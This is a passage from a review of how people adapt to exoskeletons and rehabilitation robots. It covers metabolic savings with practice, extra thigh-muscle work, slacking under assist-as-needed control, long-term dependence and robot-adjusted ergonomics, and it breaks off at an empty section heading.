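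The direction is more believable, because participants said at first that the generic pattern seemed too strong but were comfortable with it by the end. Poggensee and Collins suggest that people may have become stronger at the hip or got used to the timing and size of the push. Many also disliked the assistance at first and came to think better of it, although nobody measured preferences systematically. The best torque for a wearer on Monday may therefore be too weak by Friday, and her opinion of it may also have changed. A later section covers ways of tuning a device during this learning.

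### Less power and more benefit

During the same trials, the exoskeleton's mechanical power with the generic pattern fell along an exponential curve as walkers practised, while their metabolic savings grew. The torque followed a fixed schedule, so the fall must have come from a change in how people moved their ankles. Poggensee and Collins expect that the calf muscles worked less and the foot pointed down less at push-off, but they did not analyse muscle activity in that paper.

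Comparing patterns gives the opposite result. After the continued-optimisation group had trained, the generic pattern delivered 0.11 W/kg of net mechanical power and saved 0.95 W/kg of metabolic energy, while the tuned patterns delivered 0.23 W/kg and saved 1.21 W/kg. About twice the power therefore came with only about 27% more saving. Because the optimiser had selected the tuned patterns for their low energy cost, we can't conclude from this comparison that the extra power caused the extra saving.

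In this experiment, a reward for mechanical power would have ranked the tuned patterns above the generic one, which is correct. It would also have scored the generic pattern lower each day as people got better at using it. In the notation of the previous section, with the settings fixed and the person's behaviour $h$ changing over time,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\frac{dh}{dt} < 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{\partial V}{\partial h}\frac{dh}{dt} > 0$$

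where $J$ is now the power reward and $V$ is ease of walking. The signs are the reverse of those in reward hacking: the person's change lowers the score and improves the outcome.

A controller can favour the wrong pattern if it compares power readings from different days. Suppose the generic pattern gives a novice 0.17 W/kg and gives the same person 0.11 W/kg after training, while an inferior pattern, tried only on the first day, gave 0.14. (Only the 0.11 is a real figure.) On the last day, the inferior pattern has the higher recorded power. A controller that can raise the torque might also do so in response to the falling power, even though the decline was never a problem. Over a longer period, the reward would favour settings that people can't learn to use efficiently, because power stays high at those settings.

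Poggensee and Collins point out that this result contradicts a common assumption in exoskeleton design, that a device should put as much mechanical power as possible into the wearer. That assumption is supported by some evidence that mechanical power converts into metabolic savings at a fixed rate. They also criticize Collins's own earlier work on that relationship because its participants were not fully trained. Their result comes from one joint and one family of torque patterns, and power at the hip may behave differently.

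### Extra work at the knee

The 2021 paper did not establish which muscles had changed. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* (2024), by the same two researchers, analyses recordings from the final day's tests for ten of the participants. It excludes the re-optimisation group, whose members had not fully adapted. All ten had walked with the generic pattern, and the five from the continued-optimisation group had also walked with a pattern tuned to them. Electrodes recorded eight muscles on each leg. The table gives the change in peak muscle activity relative to zero torque.

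| Muscle | Generic pattern (peak 0.53 N·m/kg) | Tuned pattern (peak 0.65 N·m/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Soleus (calf) | −38% | −45% |
| Medial gastrocnemius (calf) | −16% | −30% |
| Lateral gastrocnemius (calf) | −38% | −35% |
| Tibialis anterior (shin), leg swinging | No significant change | +72% |
| Rectus femoris (front of thigh), foot on ground | No increase | +36% |
| Vastus medialis (front of thigh) | −13% | No increase reported |
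| Biceps femoris (back of thigh), leg swinging | No significant change | +188% |
| Semitendinosus (back of thigh), leg swinging | No significant change | +108% |

The calf muscles, which the exoskeleton assists, worked less under both patterns. With the generic pattern, the thigh muscles worked about as hard as before or slightly less. The tuned pattern had a peak torque about a fifth higher, and with it two muscles at the back of the thigh at least doubled their peak activity and one at the front worked a third harder. Activity at the front of the thigh changed most in the people with the highest tuned torque.

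The extra work plausibly comes from keeping the foot clear of the ground. At push-off the foot pointed down by 18 degrees with zero torque, 25 degrees with the generic pattern and 32 degrees with the tuned one. A foot that points further down is more likely to catch the ground as the leg swings forward. The muscles at the back of the thigh can bend the knee to lift the foot, and the shin muscle can pull the toes back up.

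This result is the clearest evidence of compensation from any exoskeleton study, because it identifies which muscles did more work, shows the effect at one level of assistance but not at a lower one, and comes from people with hours of practice. It is weaker evidence of harm. The peak turning forces at the hip and knee did not change significantly for the group, although individual knees seemed to respond differently. A percentage increase can also overstate the effect, since a muscle that does little during the swing can nearly triple its activity and still not work very hard. The researchers say only that the response should be studied over long-term use to prevent overuse injuries.

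More practice might also shrink the effect. The search necessarily gave each person less time with the final tuned pattern than with the generic one, and some reported a "lack of control" with it. Other groups have found that novices tense the shin muscle against the calf and then relax it as they learn, and the trained walkers showed no such tension with the generic pattern. Their thighs might have relaxed in the same way after another ten hours with the tuned pattern, but nobody has tested this.

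The optimiser's reward was whole-body energy use, so the thigh muscles' extra effort counted against the tuned patterns. But the savings elsewhere outweighed it, so the reward did not steer the search away from it. The reward left out other drawbacks of working a particular muscle harder, such as the risk of straining it. A reward based on calf activity alone would not have captured the increase at all. Even the four electrodes per leg that Díaz and colleagues used would have missed the largest increases, since none was on the back of the thigh.

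### Two findings about power

The 2024 results seem at first to conflict with the earlier finding that power fell. On the final day, peak positive ankle power rose from 4.62 W/kg with zero torque to 5.95 W/kg with the generic pattern and 7.45 W/kg with the tuned one. Net ankle power averaged over the stride roughly doubled with the generic pattern and nearly tripled with the tuned one.

The 2021 curve tracks the power of the motor alone under a single assistance pattern, and that power falls from the first day to the last. The 2024 totals also include the power of the walker's own muscles and tendons, and they rise with the level of assistance when different conditions are compared on a single day. A trained walker can therefore take less power from the generic pattern than she did as a novice and still push off more powerfully than she does with the motors off.

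*Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* also compares its trained walkers with less experienced people in other laboratories, and finds that assistance raised total ankle power more in the trained group. This difference may not mean that practice increases power, because the other laboratories used different devices and torques. The 2021 curve is a better guide to the effect of practice because it follows the same people with the same pattern. The 2024 analysis covered only the last day, so we don't know how the power of the walkers' own ankles changed from the first day onwards, though the public recordings could show this.

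The source of the metabolic saving isn't fully clear either. Compared with zero torque, the walkers' own ankles did 55% more net work with the generic pattern and 88% more with the tuned one, yet their calf muscles were less active and they burned less energy overall. The calf muscles may have been operating at more efficient lengths and speeds, but surface electrodes don't measure either. Mechanical work at a joint is therefore a poor stand-in for effort in a reward, even when the walker's share has been separated from the robot's.

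### Twenty-five minutes with an exoskeleton

Most laboratories can't give each participant a week of walking. Lee and Mombaur (2026), in *Identifying the Key Biomechanical Features of Movement Adaptation during Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion*, followed nine healthy novices through a session of more typical length: six minutes without the device, 25 minutes with assistance and six minutes with zero torque. The exoskeleton was a soft, cable-driven ankle device with a peak push-off torque of 0.15 to 0.21 newton-metres per kilogram, less than half the generic torque used at Stanford. Participants walked at their preferred speed, which averaged 1.14 metres per second.

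The seven people with usable breath measurements used on average 5% more energy per metre with assistance than without the exoskeleton. For five of them, energy use was gradually falling. One started more than 20% above normal walking and fell to less than 10% above it. Another improved for twelve minutes, appeared to settle and then got worse, so a reading at minute 15 would have led to a different conclusion from one at minute 25.

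This doesn't contradict the Stanford result. In the invented example above, a walker has made only about a third of the eventual improvement after 25 minutes. Lee and Mombaur also used much weaker torque, and they compared assisted walking with ordinary walking. Zero torque would have been an easier baseline for the device to beat. They kept the order of the trials fixed, so fatigue could have raised the later readings.

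They also tracked joint angles. For every 15 seconds of walking, they measured how far each joint's average path was from its average path over the final three minutes, and they counted the joint as converged once the gap stayed below 2 degrees. With assistance, ankles took from under one minute to almost 19 minutes to converge, and hips generally converged sooner. The paper gives conflicting counts for the knee: one person converged according to the results section, seven according to the discussion, and six of the nine were within the limit at the end according to the listed timings. Because each person was compared with their own final three minutes, convergence means only that their gait had stopped changing by then. It might have started changing again in a second session.

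Averaging across people hid most of this. When Lee and Mombaur averaged the nine people's joint paths and applied the same test, the ankle and hip counted as converged from the start and the knee after eight minutes, because individual deviations in opposite directions had cancelled out. An engineer who saw only the group average would think that ankles need no time to adapt.

They also asked the walkers to raise an arm if they felt they had adapted. Five of the nine did, after about nine minutes on average, with a spread nearly as large. The moments they chose did not consistently match any change in their joint angles or energy use, so asking wearers whether they are ready is not a dependable way to decide when to start measuring.

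People differ widely even after much longer practice. Poggensee and Collins report individual energy savings from 25% to 59%, and age, sex and body size did not explain the differences. Lakmazaheri and colleagues tested older adults after tuning and found changes in metabolic cost, relative to zero torque, from a 41% reduction to a 5.5% increase, so a setting with a good average score can still make walking harder for someone.

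### Why walkers change at all

The usual explanation is that people drift towards the way of walking that uses the least energy. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, using the knee-exoskeleton experiment mentioned in the previous section. The exoskeleton's resistance depended on step rate, so that the rate using the least energy was below the usual one on one day and above it on another.

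For the first 12 minutes, nobody's step rate changed much, although a small adjustment would have saved energy. Selinger and colleagues then had people try a wide range of step rates for 15 minutes, partly in time to a metronome. When the walkers could choose their own step rate again, they immediately moved towards the new optimum. They settled at 5.7% below their old step rate in one condition and 6.9% above it in the other, which saved 8.1% and 4.0% of their energy use, respectively.

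Two details are hard to explain if the walkers were simply avoiding the resistance. They did not settle at the step rate where the device resisted them least. After the metronome had held them at a rate with low resistance, they also returned within seconds to a rate with more resistance but lower total energy use. The body's known sensors of energy use are too slow to guide such a quick return, so Selinger and colleagues conclude that the walkers had learned to predict the low-energy gait and no longer had to search for it. They concede that no such experiment can exclude every other objective, but any alternative would have to account for the shifts in both directions and their approximate size.

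After the resistance was switched off, people kept the altered step rate for minutes, although it now wasted energy. A measurement taken just after the settings change may therefore still reflect the gait that suited the old settings.

The need for exploration would explain some of the Stanford results. The continued-optimisation group had a new torque pattern every two minutes, which forced them to try different ways of walking, and they learned faster than the static group. But the static group did learn, with no variety in the assistance, whereas Selinger's walkers kept their original gait until someone made them explore. Poggensee and Collins suggest that small variations from step to step, in the walker or the motor, may have been enough to start the learning. The static group also had hours to find a better gait by chance, while the knee experiment allowed twelve minutes.

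Abram, Poggensee and colleagues (2022), in *General variability leads to specific adaptation toward optimal movement policies*, studied exploration directly by measuring how much people's walking varied from step to step. In every variable analysed, variability rose when people first met a new walking condition and fell with experience. Some variables settled sooner than others, which would leave the nervous system with fewer to search over. The changes that remained accompanied a drop in energy use of about 25%, according to a summary by Simon Fraser University (2022), which also reports that each person walked on six days and spent about 30 hours in the laboratory. Those figures, and Poggensee's role in collecting the data, suggest that much of the data came from the Stanford walkers. If so, the study explains how those walkers learned but doesn't independently confirm that they did.

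Step-to-step variability is also much easier to measure than breath. *Real-Time Estimation of User Adaptation During Hip Exosuit-Assisted Walking* (2026) used motion sensors on the wearer and found that variability in step rate fell by about 66% over several days, closely tracking the fall in metabolic cost. A neural network trained on such measurements estimated how far a new wearer had adapted, and 59% of its estimates were off by no more than 10 percentage points. This could give a controller a rough estimate of how practised its user is. The estimate might not show whether the user had settled on a good gait, because the cautious walk that may have held back the re-optimisation group could also be regular.

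### Energy is not the only thing people minimise

The energy-based account works best in the conditions where researchers usually test it. Carlisle and Kuo (2023) note that minimizing energy use per metre predicts a steady walking speed of about 1.25 metres per second, which is the speed people choose in laboratories. The treadmills in the Stanford and knee experiments also ran at this speed. Carlisle and Kuo argue that more realistic walking must depend on something besides economy; a person hurrying for a train, for example, uses extra energy to save time.

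The Stanford walkers may have had goals besides saving energy. With the generic pattern, their energy use settled after 109 minutes, but the power they drew from the device took 175 minutes. For about the last hour, they were still changing how they moved their ankles but saving little additional energy. Poggensee and Collins suggest that over a long experiment, reducing muscle activity may take priority over settling into a fixed movement. In therapy, a preference for less muscle activity can turn into slacking, which the next section discusses.

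*Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that people try to limit muscle effort as well as energy use. In ordinary walking, a gait that saves energy usually spares the muscles too, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour. McDonald and colleagues separated them and found that people minimised energy use only when doing so did not increase muscle effort. When the two conflicted, people used more energy. The researchers suggest that fatigue in individual muscles may be a key influence on how people walk.

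A metabolic reward can therefore conflict with what the wearer's body is trying to do. At Stanford, the algorithm set the stronger torque, and the walkers had no control over it. Their hamstrings then worked two to three times as hard at their peak, though the walkers used less energy overall. This looks like the kind of trade-off that McDonald's walkers rejected. With a dial, some of the Stanford walkers might have turned the torque down, even if that meant using more energy.

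## Do people do less themselves and come to rely on the robot?

Stroke patients relearning to lift an arm have to do some of the lifting themselves, but many do less if a robot holds the arm up well enough. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, describes this slacking as slow and automatic.

People who slack while the robot helps do not necessarily become dependent on it, and may still be able to do the task without it later. Experiments lasting a few minutes have produced fairly good evidence of slacking, but the evidence on dependence is much weaker.

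### An arm robot that took over the lifting

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested an air-powered arm exoskeleton called Pneu-WREX on 11 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. People learn movements from their errors, so they wanted the robot to be soft enough that a patient who moved badly would see the arm go off course. But the robot's position control behaved like a spring of 109 newtons per metre, and lifting a relaxed arm to the target took about 40 newtons, so the arm would have hung 37 cm too low. A much stiffer spring would have pulled the arm along whatever the patient did.

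Their solution was to let the robot learn how much extra force the arm needed at each point in space. Reduced to the vertical direction, the learning rule is roughly

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = k\,e - \frac{F}{\tau}$$

Here $F$ is the learned lifting force, $e$ is how far the arm is below the target, and $k$ sets how fast the robot learns. The term $F/\tau$ makes the force decay over a time $\tau$. A standard adaptive controller lacks this term, so its force grows whenever the arm is too low and shrinks only when the arm rises above the target. A patient who tracks the target perfectly therefore never causes the robot to reduce its help. With the decay term, the force settles at $k\tau e$, so the robot can keep helping only while some error remains.

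The participants followed a cursor back and forth 20 times between two targets 30 cm apart at chest height. In some trials they relaxed for the first five rounds and then joined in, and in others they took part from the start. Without the drain, the robot ended up carrying nearly 100% of the arm's weight, whether the person's impairment was mild or severe. Even when people were supposed to be active throughout, the robot's force gradually rose until it matched the force needed to support a limp arm.

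With the drain, the robot's force rose linearly with the severity of impairment, as measured by a standard clinical score, so mildly impaired patients supported more of their own arm's weight. The tracking error grew but stayed below 2 cm. The same people did the same task under both controllers, so weakness can't explain why they let the robot carry everything without the drain.

Wolbrecht, Chan and Le (2007) had already found a similar result in a smaller experiment, reported in *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance*. They tested nine people with chronic stroke and three unimpaired adults, whose arms carried an extra 8.9 newtons to make the task harder. People contributed significantly more force with the drain than without it, and tracking error stayed under 1.5 cm even for the most impaired. The robot learned to lift a relaxed arm in about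 ten seconds, so it can take over well within a single exercise.

In pilot tests for their 2008 paper, Wolbrecht and colleagues told people to stay passive and raised the drain rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm into the target. They then used the highest rate at which it still could. A patient who did nothing would therefore still reach the target, so a completed movement under this form of assist-as-needed control does not prove that the patient tried.

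Neither paper shows that the extra effort improves recovery. In the 2007 paper, one woman, 11 years after her stroke, trained with the drain for three hours a week over eight weeks and improved, but there was nobody to compare her with. The 2008 paper proposes a better test, in which two groups train with different drain rates so that they make almost the same movements with different amounts of effort.

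### Why the robot should let go faster than the person

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule for how quickly help should fade. Ten healthy people walked on a treadmill while a robot attached to the lower leg pushed the leg upwards during each swing, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. The push made them step too high, and they learned over tens of steps to counteract it. Emken and colleagues treated the push as a stand-in for an injury, and programmed the same robot to assist by cancelling part of it.

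They described the person's learning from one step to the next with

$$u_{i+1} = f_H u_i - g_H e_i$$

where $u_i$ is the muscle force on step $i$, $e_i$ is the error in step height, and $g_H$ is how strongly the person corrects an error. The forgetting factor $f_H$ is the share of the muscle force that carries over to the next step if there is no error. In earlier measurements it averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An average person who stepped perfectly would therefore drop 24% of the new effort on the very next step. This is slacking expressed as a single number.

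The robot's cost combined the person's error with the robot's own force $R$:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1} - x_f)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_R R_{i+1}^2$$

Here $x_{i+1}$ is the height of the next step, $x_f$ is the height wanted, and $\lambda_R$ is the weight on force. Setting the derivative with respect to $R_{i+1}$ to zero gives a force proportional to the next error. The robot can't know that error yet, so it predicts it from the person's learning rule, treating the leg as a spring of stiffness $K$. Substituting the prediction and solving for the force gives

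$$R_{i+1} = f_R R_i - g_R K e_i + \dots, \qquad f_R = \frac{f_H}{1 + \lambda_R K^2}$$

The dots stand for a term that depends on the size of the upward push. If the robot's force is penalized at all, the denominator is greater than 1 and $f_R$ must be smaller than $f_H$. Emken and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 and an average stiffness of 3.0 newtons per centimetre, which gives an $f_R$ of 0.40. After an error-free step, the robot would then reduce its help by 60%, while the person reduces their effort by 24%. For $f_R$ to exceed $f_H$, $\lambda_R$ would have to be negative, which would reward the robot for applying force.

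Emken and colleagues switched off the push and the help without warning to find out what people had learned. Someone who has learned to press the leg down will briefly step too low. This after-effect is a good sign because it shows the person had been working against the push themselves.

With assistance, people's first errors were much smaller than without it, but the help never faded completely because the robot kept reacting to the natural variation in their steps. Emken and colleagues then made the controller ignore errors within three standard deviations of the person's usual step height. With this change, the help faded to zero for all ten people, and their after-effects did not differ significantly from those of unassisted learning.

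They also deliberately broke their own rule by setting $f_R$ to 0.90. The robot eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push for the four people tested. These participants had significantly smaller after-effects than after unassisted learning, so they had learned less.

This is decent evidence for the rule, but not quite a clean test, because the robot's controller used the known size of the push. A small $f_R$ limits the influence of that information. If only $f_R$ changed in the last experiment, then with the average values above, this term alone would settle at about 1.26 times the push. Part of the take-over may therefore have come from information that no clinical robot has about a real injury. Emken and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment is not rehabilitation. Their walkers learned within minutes, whereas patients recover over months, with weakness, spasticity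 and fatigue that the equations leave out.

### A worked example

A stripped-down model shows what these forgetting factors do to a reward. Let the whole task need an effort of 1, of which the person supplies $h$ and the robot supplies $a$. Whatever is missing is the error:

$$h_{next} = f_H h + g_H e, \qquad a_{next} = f_R a + g_R e, \qquad e = 1 - a - h$$

The person's rule has the same form as Emken's, with a plus sign because the error is now a shortfall. The robot's rule leaves out the leg's stiffness and the known push. It is also Wolbrecht's rule updated once per movement, where $f_R = 1$ means no decay. The illustrative values are 0.9 for $f_H$ and 0.3 for both gains.

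Once the two have settled, each "next" value equals the current one, so $h = g_H e/(1 - f_H)$, which is $3e$. By the same reasoning, $a$ is $1.5e$ for the robot with $f_R = 0.8$. Since $e$, $h$ and $a$ add up to 1, the error $e$ is 1/5.5, or about 0.18.

| Robot | Error during practice | Person's effort | Robot's help | First error with the robot off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
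| $f_R = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $f_R = 0.8$ | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

A reward for low tracking error alone favors the robot with $f_R = 1$, which makes the person completely passive. If the person and the robot both start from zero, the person's effort rises to 0.41 after three movements, then falls to 0.19 after 20 and 0.05 after 50. The tracking error is already below 0.1 after four movements and keeps falling slightly while nearly all the slacking happens, so it would give little warning of the problem.

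Penalizing the robot's own force changes which option is best, and doing so doesn't require measuring the person's effort. If the quantity to minimize is $e^2 + \lambda a^2$, the robot with $f_R = 0.8$ is the best of the three for any $\lambda$ between about 0.04 and 0.40. Below that range the passive outcome is best, and above it having no robot is best. Emken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weighting in their own work by judgement.

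The model also suggests that their rule is a matter of degree, because the two contributions change gradually as $f_R$ passes $f_H$. When $f_R$ is 0.9, the person and the robot each supply 0.43, and when it is 0.95, the person supplies 0.30 and the robot 0.60. With equal gains, the robot does the smaller share if it reduces its effort faster than the person does.

Measurements from a recent elbow robot confirm that tracking error reveals little about effort. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026), normalised biceps activity rose almost ninefold, from 0.028 with no load to 0.085 with a light load and 0.245 with a heavy one. Tracking error stayed at about one degree because the robot increased its help to match the load. The error would have looked the same if people had reduced their effort instead.

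When a person tired, the same controller also lowered its estimate of their strength and gave more help. That response is sensible for fatigue but wrong if the person is merely trying less, so an assist-as-needed controller has to distinguish the two.

### How common is slacking?

Some patients make less effort even after showing that they can manage with less help. Piovesan (2016), in *A Computational Index to Describe Slacking During Robot Therapy*, studied stroke survivors who practised reaching with their original level of assistance and with progressively weaker levels. Once they could move with the weaker help, they reduced their own control whenever the stronger help returned. Wolbrecht and colleagues cite a finding that people with spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy on a treadmill with a stiff walking robot than with therapists moving their legs by hand.

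Other researchers expected slacking and didn't find it. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* tested a robot that helped stroke survivors and healthy people lift the foot clear of the ground, and neither group came to rely on the help. The researchers suggest that the patients stayed motivated because a display showed them how they had done on each step, and that the healthy group's final block of 50 assisted steps may have been too short for reliance to develop.

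If Emken's average $f_H$ of 0.76 applied, a person's effort would halve in fewer than three error-free steps, so fifty steps would be plenty for that effort to fade. But the average may describe newly learned effort. Lifting the foot is a lifelong habit for a healthy walker and may fade far more slowly.

*Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* reports on two patients whose robot gave more help when their movement became less smooth. If the patients had been slacking, this help should have increased over the five trials, but it did not. Help with the size and speed of the movement never switched on, so it provides no evidence either way. The result is a useful counterexample, but two patients over five trials are too small a sample to show much about how common slacking is.

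Much of the case that people slack comes from Reinkensmeyer's group at the University of California, Irvine, and he is an author of all three experimental papers by Emken and Wolbrecht. That doesn't make the papers wrong, but it would help if another group measured the size of the effect with the same controller and different patients. Other researchers explain slacking through game theory, which a later section covers.

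*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* describes an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti, who fitted a learning model with a slacking term to data from a clinical study. Patients with a larger slacking term recovered less arm movement. This is consistent with slacking harming recovery, but it is only a correlation, and a more severe stroke might cause both.

Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that assists walking, without measures against slacking. In the other, patients stayed passive while a robot moved their wrists. Both results fit the slacking account, though two trials chosen after the fact are weak support. The small number of such trials also suggests that slacking seldom makes robot therapy worse than the alternatives,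 either because designers guard against it or because patients usually still make enough effort.

### The case for helping anyway

In the worked example, switching the robot off to prevent slacking gives the best result once the robot is removed, but the example doesn't include any benefits of assistance. A patient who can't lift an arm can't practise lifting it without help, and one who fails at every attempt may stop trying. *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* lists the usual reasons for physical help: it stimulates the senses and soft tissue, demonstrates a better movement and motivates the patient. Reinkensmeyer adds that help reconnects the intention to move with an actual movement, and that his group has measured gains in motivation and in patients' belief in their own ability.

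Practice takes a great many repetitions. In the EXCITE trial, stroke patients wore a mitt on the good hand to force use of the weak one and trained for up to six hours a day, which few patients can manage. Reinkensmeyer's group built a moving arm support for wheelchairs, and hospital patients with severe arm weakness used it to add about 300 movements a day without direct supervision.

A little slacking may be worth accepting for that much practice. In the worked example, 100 movements without a robot add up to about 73 units of the person's effort. If help at $f_R = 0.8$ made 300 movements possible, the total would be about 162, although each movement would take less effort. With $f_R = 1$, the total never passes 10, however many movements the person makes. Extra practice can therefore make up for a partial loss of effort but not for a complete take-over. The example can't show whether recovery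 follows total effort or depends more on effort at the limit of what someone can do.

Emken and colleagues see assistance as most useful where errors are dangerous or discouraging, as when a patient might trip. Where errors are harmless, their method may slow learning because it exposes people to the difficulty gradually. They suggest that a robot could instead speed up learning by exaggerating errors.

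A hiker or a warehouse worker wants to do less, so slacking is a problem only if it leaves them weaker or clumsier after they take the device off.

### After-effects and lasting losses

Motor learning research has long included a similar worry, the guidance hypothesis, which holds that physical guidance can improve performance during practice but make learning worse, because learners come to rely on it. *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* cites studies in which people learned a new relation between hand and screen movements less well with a guiding force than without one. One reason, according to the paper, is that people adapt to everything they feel, including the guidance, and this adaptation gets in their way when the guidance stops.

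Guidance does teach some things. In *Real-time motion force-feedback system with predictive-vision for improving motor accuracy*, a robot set the timing of the wrist in novice golfers' swings, and the golfers still had that timing seven days later. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* found that a joystick that guided the hand helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair. The paper suggests that guidance is particularly good for teaching timing, such as when to begin a turn. It also cites work in which people learned the timing of a complicated curve from a robot but not its shape. Beginners tend to benefit, while people who were already skilled gained little.

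This suggests that showing a patient when to push is different from pushing for them. The golfers still had to swing the club, but when Wolbrecht's controller didn't gradually reduce its assistance, patients didn't have to lift their own arms. They could therefore learn little from the movement, however well timed it was.

Poor performance just after a robot switches off may be only an after-effect. In the worked example, the person who had become passive starts with an error of 1.00, and the next errors are 0.70, 0.52 and 0.41. After five movements the error is 0.31, close to the 0.25 of someone who never had a robot. The equations can't produce a lasting loss, because $f_H$ and $g_H$ are constant and no term represents strength. Emken and colleagues relied on the same kind of recovery when they had people walk 100 steps without a push or help, which was enough to return them to a novice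 state before the next test.

After-effects occur with industrial devices too. In *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics*, people wore an unpowered back-support exoskeleton for 75 minutes, and changes in their gait remained after they took it off. An after-effect from one session doesn't show that the device harmed anyone.

A loss counts as dependence only if it outlasts the after-effects and doesn't also occur in similar people who never had the robot. A later section covers how to build a removal test around that comparison.

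### Weeks and months with an exoskeleton

The longer studies mostly report that people get better at moving without the robot, or stay the same. In *Exoskeleton gait training on real-world terrain improves spatiotemporal performance in cerebral palsy*, people with cerebral palsy trained with a powered ankle exoskeleton. Afterwards they walked 11% faster with it and 8% faster without it than before training. Most of the gain carried over to unassisted walking, which one would not expect if they had simply learned to rely on the motors. However, the study compares them with their own earlier speed, so it doesn't show whether the same amount of walking without the exoskeleton would have helped as much.

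Hwang and Cho (2024), in *Effects of a Gait Training Program Using a Walking-Assist Wearable Robot*, report that 23 people aged 65 or over also had stronger legs and did better on walking and balance tests after 12 sessions in six weeks. Seven of the 30 people recruited had dropped out, and there was no control group. The robot also resisted the walkers in part of the programme, so the strength gain may have come more from the resistance than from the help. *Feasibility and Effects of a Gait Assistance and Gait Resistance Training Program* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same programme and lists WIRobotics, a robotics company, among its authors' affiliations.

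A randomised trial had less encouraging results for fitness, though not for dependence. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, veterans with spinal cord injuries either had an exoskeleton at home as well as their wheelchairs or used only their wheelchairs. The exoskeleton group didn't have significantly better physical or mental health, or lose significantly more body fat. They used the device for an average of only 86 minutes a week, which may have been too little to help or harm them.

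*Upper Limb Muscle Strength and Wheelchair-Related Abilities Following an Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking Programme* found neither meaningful gains nor harm in the arms of long-term wheelchair users. Dependence means something different for these people because many of them already couldn't walk without a device.

Muscle wasting is more of a concern for a warehouse worker who wears a back support for eight hours a day. *What We Know*, a page by HeroWear, which sells such devices, cites periodic medical tests at Toyota between 2016 and 2019 that found no loss of strength. It also cites an Italian study that followed workers for six months and found no adverse clinical effects, which HeroWear takes to mean no muscle loss. The checks it lists for that study are doctors' visits, movement analysis, questionnaires and stability tests, none of which directly measures strength. The Toyota tests are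 therefore the more relevant evidence, but HeroWear, which reports them, has an interest in the result.

Some trials show that wearing a device on the back doesn't have to weaken it. In *Effect of treatment on back pain and back extensor strength*, older women with osteoporosis gained 27% in back strength while using an activating spinal brace, and two earlier trials found gains of 72% and 73% after six months. But this type of brace is meant to make the back muscles work, whereas a lifting exoskeleton is meant to spare them, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of a device that takes over part of the load.

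Independent long-term research on workers is scarce. *Occupational exoskeletons*, a review from 2021, found that nobody had yet run a large, long-term controlled study of injuries. Three years later, *Biomechanical Effects of Using a Passive Exoskeleton for the Upper Limb* still reported no long-term studies in real workplaces. It notes that tests of simulated work last from a few seconds to 45 minutes, and direct observation in the field covers one shift at most. Most participants are young men who don't do the job for a living. A worker's back could slowly weaken over two years of daily use without any of these studies detecting it.

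One planned study will measure strength over a longer period. Clinical Trials Finder lists the 12-month programme as recruiting. It is for 100 people with weak or impaired legs, who will use a French-made exoskeleton at least once a week and can continue for a second year. According to MedPath, the researchers will measure the strength of the hip, knee and ankle muscles at the start and after 4, 12, 16 and 24 months. Because all the participants will use the exoskeleton, the study won't show whether a fall in strength came from the device or from their illness, or whether a rise was smaller than ordinary therapy would have achieved.

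## What happens to posture when a robot shares assembly work?

A collaborative robot arm usually holds the part without touching the worker, but it can still change her posture because her hands have to go wherever the part is. Some researchers use this to lower ergonomic scores such as RULA. Sensors estimate the worker's joint angles, software turns them into a score, and the robot moves the part or takes over a task when the score gets too high.

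### Moving the workpiece

Shafti, Ataka and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Robot-assisted Ergonomics*, built an early version that works in four steps.

1. A depth camera locates the worker's shoulder, elbow, hand and other joints. Motion sensors on a glove and wristband supply the wrist angles.
2. Software computes the arm section of RULA. If the score is 1, the best possible, the robot does nothing.
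3. If the score is 2 or more, the software looks for the part of the arm responsible. It checks first for an arm held out to the side, then for a bent wrist, then for an arm too far forward or back.
4. The robot shifts or turns the workpiece by the amount that would bring that part of the arm back to its best angle.

The last step uses geometry to convert the arm's angle into a shift of the workpiece. If an upper arm of length $a$ points forward at an angle $\alpha$ from vertical, the elbow is $a\sin\alpha$ in front of its position when the arm hangs straight down, and $a(1-\cos\alpha)$ above it. For a 30 cm upper arm at 45 degrees, that is 21 cm forward and 9 cm up. The robot therefore brings the workpiece 21 cm closer and 9 cm lower, and the worker's hand is supposed to follow.

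Five people tested the system, each holding a 900 g load, about the weight of a welding gun, and reaching for six targets on a cardboard box held by the robot. They went through the targets three times with the robot adjusting the box and three times with the box still. The arm score stayed near 1 for every target when the robot adjusted the box, but rose as high as 3 for the three targets on the underside when the box was still. The other three targets were comfortable to reach either way. Estimated muscle effort did not differ significantly between the two conditions, which Shafti and colleagues expected because the load was the same and none of the postures was extreme.

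The study's design makes the low scores less impressive. The robot kept adjusting the box until the score was low, and the 20-second recording for each target began only after it had finished. The participants had also agreed not to move their feet or use their trunk, so their arms had to follow the box. The score covered only the arm, so it would not have included any strain in the neck or back.

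### Reassigning the task

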